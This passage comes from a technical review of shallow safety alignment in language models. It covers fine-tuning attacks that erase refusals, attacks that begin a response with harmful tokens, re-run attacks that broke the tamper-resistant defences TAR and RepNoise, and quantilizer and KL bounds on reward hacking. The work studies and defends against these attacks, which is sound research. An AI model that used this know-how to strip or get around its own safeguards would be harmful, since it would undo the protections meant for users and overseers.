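They took readings at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, the standard text that follows a request and marks the start of the model's turn. The model computes the first token of its answer at the second position.

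At the end of the request, the old probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models. Their AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, was at least 0.9987, even for a Ministral model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

At the end of the template, by contrast, harmful requests had moved toward the harmless ones, which stayed where they were. The table gives the distance between the two groups relative to its value before fine-tuning, as a median over the fine-tuned models. "Weakened" means that harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points.

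| Probe | End of request, weakened | End of request, kept | End of template, weakened | End of template, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Probe retrained after fine-tuning | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Original probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Probe for the length of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The last row is a control, a probe for something unrelated to harm. It also gets worse at the end of the template, because fine-tuning disturbs the activations there in general. But the harmfulness reading fell further in models whose refusals had weakened than in models that kept refusing. Across all 138 models, the rank correlation between this reading and the rise in compliance was −0.87. Within a model, the harmful requests it answered had also moved further toward the harmless side than those it still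 refused.

In runs that ended with weaker refusals, the distance at the end of the template had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of 200 training steps, close to its final 0.45, while compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This order fits the idea that the internal change leads to the loss of refusals, but doesn't prove it.

These results have two limits. A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. The near-perfect scores are also partly due to the choice of test requests, because the harmful and harmless ones came from different collections. On ordinary requests from unseen collections, the AUROC was only 0.83 to 0.96 even before fine-tuning, but the contrast between the two positions still held.

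Cao and colleagues found that the separation along the refusal direction fell to 0.43 times its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 0.88 in the others. The separation along the corresponding direction at the end of the request was 1.01 times its original size in both groups.

Zhang and colleagues found that they could still detect harm from a model's activations partway through a harmful answer. They inserted the tokens that normally open the model's turn into the middle of a response and trained a linear probe on the activations there. The probe distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy across model families. Probes on the last token the model had written were consistently less accurate. Without the inserted tokens, the model mostly continues the harmful answer even though this information is available throughout.

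### Where refusal loses to compliance

Guo and colleagues tracked how the choice between refusal and compliance develops across layers using the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to activations from earlier layers to get a score for each word. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliance words rose earlier and higher, so the model complied. Starting the weakened model's response with a fixed refusal phrase cut the harmful response rate by 50% with no further training, which resembles what Qi and colleagues saw in base models.

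Guo and colleagues locate the cause in the last layers, partly because swapping activations between the original and fine-tuned models had the most effect there. But this test favors the last layer because the final activation almost entirely determines the output, so replacing it nearly always replaces the decision too. The earliest layer at which a swap has an effect matters more.

Cao and colleagues found that the activations of models that lost refusals and models that kept them began to differ earlier, between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers. In five of eight models, the difference was visible by the halfway point.

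*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) applied the logit lens to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. "Sorry" never ranked first before layer 22, and it ranked first in all 17 cases by layer 23. This shows when the word became the top prediction, but the refusal may have been determined several layers earlier.

### Sensitive directions in the weights

Safety could also be concentrated in a small part of the weights. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, try to explain why training on harmless tasks damages it so often. They measure the damage as the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on safety-related requests. For a small change in the weights $\Delta\theta$, this is approximately

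$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how strongly the output distribution responds to a change in each direction. Moving 0.1 along a direction with a sensitivity of 100 changes the output distribution by 0.5 nats, while the same move along a direction with a sensitivity of 0.01 changes it by 0.00005 nats. Springer and colleagues estimated parts of $F$ for two small models and found that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity.

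That might seem reassuring. In a model with billions of weights, a random update would almost entirely miss a handful of sensitive directions. But fine-tuning updates aren't random, and Springer and colleagues argue that even an update that starts out harmless may not stay so. The direction of steepest descent changes as the weights move. With $g$ for the gradient at the start and $t$ for training time,

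$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3)$$

If $g$ avoids the sensitive directions, the first term does no damage. The second term can still point into them, and the distance traveled along them then grows as $t^2$. The damage grows with the square of that distance, so it grows at least as fast as $t^4$. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, so a short run could look safe while a slightly longer one did not.

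This fourth-power law requires that the original model behave perfectly on safety requests, that $g$ start with almost no component in the sensitive directions, and that the second term point into them. The theorem holds only early in training, and if $g$ initially overlaps even slightly with the sensitive directions, it guarantees nothing at the very start.

Springer and colleagues measured how much each finished weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. They did not measure the second term, which they say takes too much compute to calculate for models of this size. When they trained all the weights, the overlap distinguished datasets that damaged safety from those that didn't, with one exception. With LoRA, it didn't show the same clear relationship. The experiments support the idea that some directions matter much more than others, but they do not test the fourth-power law.

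Guo and colleagues also found that sensitivity is more concentrated for safety than for general knowledge. Before safety training, the top direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for safety and 27% for a science quiz. But safety training made the model about 100 times less sensitive in most layers, which seems to conflict with the picture of safety as a sharp ridge. After training on 100 harmless examples, sensitivity in the last layer rose by a factor of 11.2 for safety and 1.2 for the quiz.

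The large changes in sensitivity may come partly from how it was measured. The measure uses the gradients of refusals, which are small when the model already assigns refusals a high probability. Safety training would lower this measure just by making refusals more probable, and losing refusals would raise it again. The changes therefore aren't necessarily evidence of a separate cause of the collapse.

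### What is shallow about shallow alignment

The word "shallow" best describes the output, because that is where Qi and colleagues measured it. At least along harmful answers, the divergence between a safety-trained model and its base is high over the first few tokens and low afterward. This doesn't show that safety training changes only a few weights or only the last layers. Every token passes through the same weights, so a change that appears mainly in the first few tokens could involve any of them.

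A few sensitive weight directions could control refusal throughout an answer, so safety behavior that is concentrated in the weights is not necessarily shallow in the response. Springer and colleagues provide evidence about which directions matter, but not about how many tokens those directions affect.

The internal measurements suggest that recognizing a harmful request is only weakly linked to refusing it. After harmless fine-tuning, the models still carried information that a request was harmful, but it had less influence on how they began to answer. This also explains why a few safety examples were enough to restore refusals in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. The model could relearn how to respond to harmful requests without having to relearn how to recognize them.

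In chat models that answer immediately, a weak link between internal information about harm and refusal occurs together with shallow safety behavior in the output, because the decision to refuse has to show in the first words. The link is the better guide to what fine-tuning can break. Fine-tuning on a small budget could preserve nearly all of a model's information about harm and still make the small change that stops it from refusing. It is still unproved that the information researchers can read from the model is the same information it used when it still refused.

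### Models that reason before answering

Many recent models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before the answer the user sees. Their first tokens are part of this reasoning, so a refusal does not have to begin in those tokens.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether a reasoning model's refusal is determined before it starts to reason. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, sampled five chains of thought for each prompt, and sampled five final answers for each chain. In all four models, answers were much more consistent when the chain of thought was fixed than when it varied, which would not happen if the outcome were determined before the reasoning. For GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was almost certain once the reasoning was complete.

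They then tested when the model decides whether to comply by keeping the first sentence of its reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and having it rewrite the rest. They used 32 prompts on which the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. In one case, two alternative opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sentences had similar effects on another model distilled from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually.

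Safety behavior can therefore be shallow in a reasoning model too, with the first sentence of its reasoning playing the same role as an opening "I cannot" in an answer. Training may explain the difference between the two models. The DeepSeek model learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning and taught it to reason about safety policies. But the models also differ in size. The result may not apply to clearly harmful requests, because the models wavered on the prompts tested.

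Erasing the refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four of these models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and it typically reduced performance on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) tested the separate roles of activations and written reasoning in the same 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Steering the activations reversed 39% of refusals when the original reasoning stayed in place, 70% when it was removed, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning during steering. The new reasoning kept 48% of the effect after the steering stopped. So the written reasoning can help preserve a refusal, or carry a change toward compliance into the final answer.

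Token-by-token divergence follows a different pattern when a model assesses a request before answering it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request, states a decision and then responds. The divergence between the safety-trained version and an unaligned version with the same format was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and then faded. Both versions differed sharply from the base model at the first token because the base model began answering immediately. High divergence from a base model can therefore reflect a new format as much as a change in how the model responds to harmful requests.

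*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that the divergence of two earlier safety-trained reasoning models, STAR-1 and SafeChain, from the base model was low or declined steadily as their reasoning went on, while its own model stayed further from the base model. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that a model trained to reason about safety had a high divergence throughout the response on safety data and a very low one on general data. This difference makes it less likely that training only changed the format of the responses. Neither paper's result shows that the later divergence makes the model refuse, and a divergence that is low throughout may only mean that training changed little.

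Reasoning training can also change a model's output much more than the instruction training before it. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) measured the divergence between versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. It was between 17 and 23 from the base model to the instruction-trained version, depending on the prompts, and between 325 and 474 from the instruction-trained version to three reasoning models, at least 14 times as much. Longer responses could account for part of the gap, since divergence adds up over tokens. The values were about the same for ordinary and adversarial prompts, so the shift wasn't specific to safety.

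Fine-tuning can stop a reasoning model from reasoning. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on their harmless datasets. Before this training, the model finished its reasoning on 249 of 288 harmful requests. After training on everyday instructions or coding tasks, it finished a passage of reasoning in at most 50 of 676 test answers. The probes still detected harmfulness at the end of the request. But when a model's refusals depend on its reasoning, a small change to the first tokens may prevent them by making the model skip the reasoning and answer immediately.

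## Experiments that deepen safety training or restrict fine-tuning

If safety training mostly changes how a response begins, two remedies should help. A developer could train the model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer, or whoever fine-tunes the model later could keep the opening tokens from changing much. Qi and colleagues tried both in the paper that named shallow safety alignment, so their experiments also test that premise. A developer can build the first remedy into the weights before releasing the model, but the second works only if whoever fine-tunes the model applies it.

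### Training a model to recover from a harmful beginning

Qi and colleagues made the kind of training example that ordinary safety data lack. In these recovery examples, the response starts with part of a harmful answer and then breaks off into a refusal. With $x$ for the request, $h$ for the harmful answer and $r$ for the refusal, the training objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

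Here $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term trains the model to repeat its earlier answers $y'$ to harmless requests $x'$, so that it stays useful. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and used 256 harmful requests. They started from the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat because Meta had not published its safety training.

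The training made the model diverge more from the base model on the later tokens of harmful answers. When a response began with five harmful tokens, the harmful response rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 harmful tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model became only slightly less useful, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model on everyday instructions falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

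This test is not demanding because the model had trained on harmful beginnings, so attacks absent from the training are better evidence. The success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% for an attack that searches for text to append to the request, and from 54.9% to 11.3% for one that samples answers under many settings and keeps the worst. The shallowness explanation predicts both drops.

Recovery training helped less against harmful fine-tuning. The table shows harmful response rates after each kind of further training, on ordinary requests with no harmful text placed in the response.

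| Data used in later fine-tuning | Original Llama-2-7B-Chat | With recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| 100 examples that teach obedience | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |

The recovery-trained model kept nearly all its refusals after harmless fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still made it answer more than half of the requests. This is probably because harmful examples train every token of a harmful answer, so the model learns to continue such an answer as well as begin it, which is the opposite of what the recovery examples taught.

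Training can also affect later tokens without recovery examples. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used DPO with preference pairs ordered from easy to hard. A pair counts as easy if the untrained model's own response already resembles the safe one. Training has three stages, and after each one the current model becomes the new reference model. They applied this method to versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B that no longer had built-in refusals.

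They measured how much training lowered the log probability of each token in a harmful answer. At positions 20 to 100, the average drop was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. If the logarithms are natural, the tokens became about 27 times less likely with standard DPO and about 8,100 times with the curriculum. When responses began with harmful tokens, the average harmful response rate was 45% after standard DPO and 23% after the curriculum.

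It is unclear whether the curriculum deepens safety training or just adds more of it. Total suppression over the first 128 tokens roughly tripled, so it must have grown about as much near the start as later. Replacing the reference model also lets the final model move further from its starting point, because DPO penalizes distance only from the current reference. Kumar and colleagues tested unfamiliar requests and jailbreaks but not harmful fine-tuning, so we don't know how much of that training the deeper suppression would withstand. In a comparison of three Qwen3 sizes with one run each, the curriculum's advantage over standard DPO on unfamiliar harmful requests grew from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 29 points at 8 billion.

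A model that has learned to recover from harmful text at one point in a response may not recover at others. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on recovery examples that each began with 50 harmful tokens. The harmful response rate was then 3.8% after 25 harmful tokens and 20.9% after 100. When harmful text interrupted a refusal, the rate was 18.4–34.3%, depending on the length of the interruption. Training on interruptions throughout the response reduced those rates to 2.7–5.9%, and the resulting model handled harmful openings almost as well as the one trained only on openings.

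Zhang and colleagues tested a Gemma 2 model that had received recovery training. After 500 harmful tokens, it refused 47% to 61% of the time on four sets of requests, while the original model almost never refused. Just 50 steps of harmless fine-tuning on Alpaca reduced the trained model's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

That result may not contradict the low rates in the table after harmless fine-tuning, because Qi and colleagues tested ordinary requests, where the model only has to open with a refusal. A model could still do this after losing the newer behavior of switching to a refusal partway through an answer. The models and the training data also differ.

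### Limiting change at the first five tokens

Qi and colleagues also left the safety training as it was and changed the objective of the later fine-tuning. Their objective compares the probability of each training token with its probability under the original safety-trained model:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\right], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

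The effect is easier to see in the gradient. It is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for each token, multiplied by a weight

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\beta_t}}$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its original one. Suppose training has made a token ten times as likely as it was. With $\beta_t = 2$, the weight is 0.02, so further examples barely raise the probability. With $\beta_t = 0.5$ the weight is 0.48, and with $\beta_t = 0.1$ it is 0.89, which is close to ordinary training. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later tokens.

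This weighting suits refusals because the opening of a harmful answer starts out very unlikely. A token with a probability of 0.001 has to become 500 times as likely to reach 0.5, and the weight shrinks long before that. A later token that already has a probability of 0.5 can at most double in probability. The weight never reaches zero, though, so the objective slows change at the opening without setting a hard limit on divergence.

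After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmful response rate of 88.9% with the ordinary objective and 4.6% with the constrained one. For Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%. When the data was harmless, constrained fine-tuning kept most of the gains from ordinary fine-tuning. Llama's scores on conversation summaries and database queries were within two points of those from ordinary fine-tuning. On GSM8K, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7%, while constrained fine-tuning raised it to 37.4%, a gain about a quarter smaller. Gemma's GSM8K accuracy was no lower with constrained fine-tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning.

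Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama with the limit equally strong at every token, to find out whether its position matters. The first two columns of results are harmful response rates, and the last is accuracy after training on GSM8K.

| Strength of the limit | After 100 harmful examples | After 100 obedience examples | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 88.9% | 79.5% | 41.7% |
| 0.1 at every token | 86.2% | 41.6% | 39.4% |
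| 0.5 at every token | 7.2% | 17.1% | 34.8% |
| 2 at every token | 0.5% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| 0.5, then 2, then 0.1 | 4.6% | 8.1% | 37.4% |

Limiting every token at a strength of 0.1 offers almost no protection against harmful examples. A strength of 2 at every token protects refusals but leaves the model far worse at math than before training. The best compromise is a tight limit over the first few tokens and a loose one afterward, which is good evidence that a budget for this kind of model should be tight at the opening of the response. The advantage over a moderate limit everywhere is modest, however. With a strength of 0.5 at every token, the model is nearly as well protected against harmful examples and scores 2.6 points lower on GSM8K.

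At the start of training, every ratio $\rho_t$ and every weight is 1, so the first gradient step is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without this warmup, the harmful response rate under the constrained objective was 29.1% after fine-tuning on harmful examples and 69.6% after fine-tuning on obedience examples.

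With harmless data, the gradual start provides most of the protection. It cut Llama's harmful response rate after training on conversation summaries from 23.4% to 3.8% with no limit on any token, and adding the limit lowered the rate only to 3.2%. In a separate run on the same data, most of the increase in harmful responses also came early. The rate reached 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% after more than 600. Qi and colleagues suggest that the chat model gives high probability to opening with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the training answers begin directly. This mismatch causes large early updates to the opening tokens, which may disrupt refusals by accident.

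Both models in these experiments answer without reasoning first. In a model that does reason first, the decision to refuse may form well after the fifth token, where this limit is loose. The harmful datasets also came from the researchers' earlier work, so none was designed to get around the limit.

The constrained objective is most practical for a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, because the company chooses the objective. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary objective instead.

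### Checking for harm while the model writes

A company that runs the model can also intervene after training. Any-Depth Alignment, a method from Zhang and colleagues, interrupts a response at regular intervals and inserts the tokens that normally open the model's turn, as in their probe experiment. One version then lets the model write up to 20 tokens and stops the response if they contain a refusal. The other applies a linear probe to the activations and stops the response if the probe detects harm.

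With the probe, the method caught nearly all harmful responses in the open models tested, even after 2,500 harmful tokens. For Gemma 2, it wrongly stopped at most 1.8% of responses on any of eight harmless test sets. It also held up much better under fine-tuning than recovery training did. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, it still caught more than 99% of responses that began with 100 harmful tokens. After harmful fine-tuning, it caught about 90% in Gemma 2 and nearly all in Llama 2.

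These results fit the earlier finding that fine-tuned models keep information about harm but stop acting on it. The probe uses that information from outside the model, so it matters less whether the model itself still refuses. A few harmful tokens can reach the user before the check stops the response. Zhang and colleagues also note that the method cannot guarantee safety when people run their own copy of a model, because they can switch the checks off.

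### Safeguards for models that anyone can train

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any remaining protection has to work without the cooperation of the people who train or run it. One approach is to prepare the model for hostile fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate short fine-tuning attacks during safety training and adjust the weights so that the model remains safe afterward. Their method, TAR, minimizes

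$$\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\,L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $a(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack $a$. The first loss is low if the safeguard survives that attack, and the second is low if the model keeps its general abilities. The two $\lambda$ values set the relative weight of these losses.

Tamirisa and colleagues mainly used TAR to suppress knowledge relevant to weapons. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70.5% of multiple-choice biosecurity questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. After TAR, the model's accuracy averaged 35.2% across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, which were usually 500 steps long. With older methods, the attacks brought accuracy back to between 61% and 66%. TAR lowered general accuracy by 10.6 points on average.

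TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the average harmful response rate was 63.9% with TAR, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary safety-trained model.

An average over attacks is a poor measure of security, because an attacker can try many and keep the best result. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the original attacks on TAR, each 1,000 steps long, with five random seeds. In the original tests, two of these attacks failed completely and the third recovered only part of the knowledge. In the rerun, the best result for every attack was above 60% accuracy, close to the unprotected model's score. Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed resistance to 5,000 steps, but a later version of their paper claims hundreds.

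RepNoise, a defense that Rosati and colleagues designed to protect refusals, had the same weakness. In its original tests, the protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. But the test code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled them and ran the attack five times, the worst result at two of the learning rates was about as harmful as an unprotected model's.

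They also found side effects of TAR that the original tests had missed. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, often because the model wrote nonsense. The harmful response rate on HEx-PHI rose from 4.3% to 18.8%, so training the model to lack one kind of dangerous knowledge weakened its refusals of other requests.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks still work against defenses of this kind. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a goal, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations without any training. *TamperTest* measures safety throughout a fine-tuning run instead of only before and after it, which should show how soon a safeguard starts to fail.

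Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter, a list of keywords, removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The models' general abilities did not noticeably suffer.

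The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what the best defenses added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid one of those defenses.

This supports the idea that harmful fine-tuning usually exposes abilities a model already has. When the knowledge is missing, fine-tuning has to teach it, which takes far more data. The comparison with refusals is limited because O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew, not whether they would answer harmful requests. Filtering also can't do much about harms that need only ordinary skills, such as writing insults. Even 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens used to pretrain these models.

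A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the biology questions. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. But none of the defenses they tested, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning together with a passage containing the answer.

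## Mathematical results on what a small budget can guarantee

A limit on KL divergence applies to any training data and any method, so one can calculate what it rules out without trying every attack. Take the run in which Qi and colleagues raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful response rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. On those test requests, the average divergence per response from the original safety-trained model must have been at least

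$$0.879 \ln\frac{0.879}{0.015} + 0.121 \ln\frac{0.121}{0.985} \approx 3.3 \text{ nats}$$

or 4.8 bits. A divergence budget below 3.3 nats on these requests would have made that result impossible.

### The cost of reversing refusals

The formula gives a minimum because it counts only the shift in probability between harmful and harmless responses. By the chain rule, the full divergence is this amount plus the average divergence within each group. The second term is zero only if fine-tuning leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. In practice, fine-tuning also changes wording, length and style, which adds to the total.

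The required KL divergence is even higher if the original model's 1.5% harmful-response rate comes from a few requests. With 330 test requests, 1.5% is about five harmful responses. If the original model had a 1.5% chance of answering each request harmfully, the minimum is 3.3 nats, the lowest for any way of spreading the 1.5% across requests. Suppose instead that it always answered the same five harmfully and had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so on each of the other 325. To reach 87.9% overall, fine-tuning would have to raise the rate on those 325 to about 87.7%, which requires about 11.7 nats for each, or 11.6 nats averaged over all 330.

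The choice of reference model matters even more. The Llama-2-7B base model already has a harmful response rate of 68.6%, so the minimum budget for reaching 87.9% is only 0.10 nats when measured from that model. The same budget measured from the safety-trained model would keep the harmful response rate below 10%.

Even a small budget per token can also allow a large change to the opening of a response. An average of 0.05 nats per token allows 15 nats over a 300-token response, and all of them could go to the opening. That is enough to make the model always use an opening that the reference model would choose once in 3.3 million responses. Longer responses make the limit looser, because the total allowance grows with length while the divergence needed to change the opening stays the same.

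### Limiting how much more likely any response can become

A KL limit constrains an average, so some responses can become far more likely as long as others change little. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits every response separately, because it samples from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of the reference model's responses in their original proportions. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formal definition and proves the basic property. With $D(a)$ for the reference model's probability of response $a$ and $Q(a)$ for the quantilizer's,

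$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

The responses that survive the cut originally had a total probability of $q$, and dividing by $q$ makes their probabilities add up to 1. Everything else drops to zero. (A response on the boundary may get a smaller increase.)

The quantilizer multiplies each response's probability by at most $1/q$. Adding these bounds shows that a set of responses with total probability $p$ under the reference model has probability at most $p/q$ under the quantilizer. The divergence is the average of $\ln(Q(a)/D(a))$ over the quantilizer's responses, so it is at most $\ln(1/q)$ because no term in the average exceeds that value.

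With $p$ = 1.5% and $q$ = 0.1, the harmful response rate can't exceed 15%, and the divergence can't exceed 2.3 nats. A KL limit of 2.3 nats on its own gives much weaker protection:

| Fraction kept, $q$ | Highest harmful rate for the quantilizer | Highest divergence, $\ln(1/q)$ | Highest harmful rate under a KL limit of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.69 nats | 31% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 2.30 nats | 69% |
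| 0.05 | 30% | 3.00 nats | 82% |
| 0.015 | 100% | 4.20 nats | 100% |

In the second row, harmful responses can become up to 46 times as likely under the KL limit and up to 10 times as likely under the quantilizer. In the last row, neither method guarantees any limit on harmful responses. Once $q$ is as small as the reference model's harmful response rate, all the responses the quantilizer keeps could be harmful.

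Best-of-$n$ sampling, a common and simpler method, has a similar guarantee. The model writes $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. It can return a harmful response only if at least one of the $n$ is harmful, so the harmful response rate is at most $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the reference model's rate. For ten samples and a reference rate of 1.5%, this bound is 14%.

All these ceilings assume the worst case, in which the score favors harmful responses as much as possible. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for what happens with a particular reward. When training maximizes a reward $r$ minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by a weight $w$ proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. The change in the average of any other quantity $h$ is then its covariance with that weight under the reference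 model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[h] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(h, w)$$

The weights average 1 over all responses. If the weights of harmful responses average 1 too, the harmful response rate stays at 1.5%, and if they average 10, it rises to 15%. So a reward unrelated to harm doesn't change the harmful response rate, at least if training finds the exact optimum. A dataset of harmful answers corresponds to a reward that directly favors harm.

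Quantilizers also limit the expected cost of mistakes. According to *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the reference, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. *When to use quantilization* explains that if no action may become more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the reference, a quantilizer achieves the highest possible expected score, because it gives the top-scoring actions the full increase and the rest zero probability.

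The strength of the guarantee depends on how good the reference is. For the Llama-2-7B base model, $p/q$ with $q$ = 0.1 is 6.86, which places no limit on a probability because probabilities never exceed 1. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates the same problem with a toy model small enough to solve exactly. The reference earns a true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrated an output that was already common, a tightly restricted policy's true reward still fell to 0.04. When the proxy overrated rare outputs instead, a policy from the same restricted family ended at 0.60. Staying close to the reference protects against proxy errors on outputs that are rare under the reference, but a policy can exploit an error on a common output without moving far.

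Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee too. Choosing one token at a time with $q = 0.1$ can make a particular five-token opening 100,000 times as likely, so a quantilizer should rank whole responses instead. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, assuming that the unknown cost has a bounded average under the reference.

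Carey shows that the best guarantee also depends on what the proxy leaves out. If the missing part of the goal can be arbitrarily bad but only moderately good, quantilization has the best guarantee. If it can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation of the reference has any guarantee. On three simulated tasks, quantilizers outperformed agents that maximized the proxy, but they beat imitation substantially on only one, controlling a hopping robot. They did somewhat worse than imitation at video pinball, the only task that met the theorem's conditions. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution the theorem describes.

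Ordinary fine-tuning offers no such guarantee. The fine-tuning run by Qi and colleagues made harmful responses 59 times as likely on average, a larger increase than any quantilizer with $q$ above 0.017 could cause.

### When the reference model imitates people

So far the reference has been a model whose harmful response rate researchers can measure. Often, though, the real standard is the behavior of a group of trusted people, which the reference model only imitates. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to the imitator and still be very far from the people's behavior.

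Prediction training makes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{people} \parallel \text{imitator})$ small. This penalizes the imitator for giving low probability to things people do, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to things people never do. A KL limit in reinforcement learning keeps $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy} \parallel \text{imitator})$ small. Together, these two bounds still don't limit $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy} \parallel \text{people})$, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

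A counterexample needs only two coins, with heads standing for an action that people never take. The people's coin always lands tails. The imitator's coin lands heads 1% of the time, and the policy uses the same coin as the imitator. The divergence from the people to the imitator is $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats, and the policy's divergence from the imitator is zero. But the policy's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action they never take. Heads is still rare in this example, but a policy with a divergence budget of 4.6 nats could make it certain.

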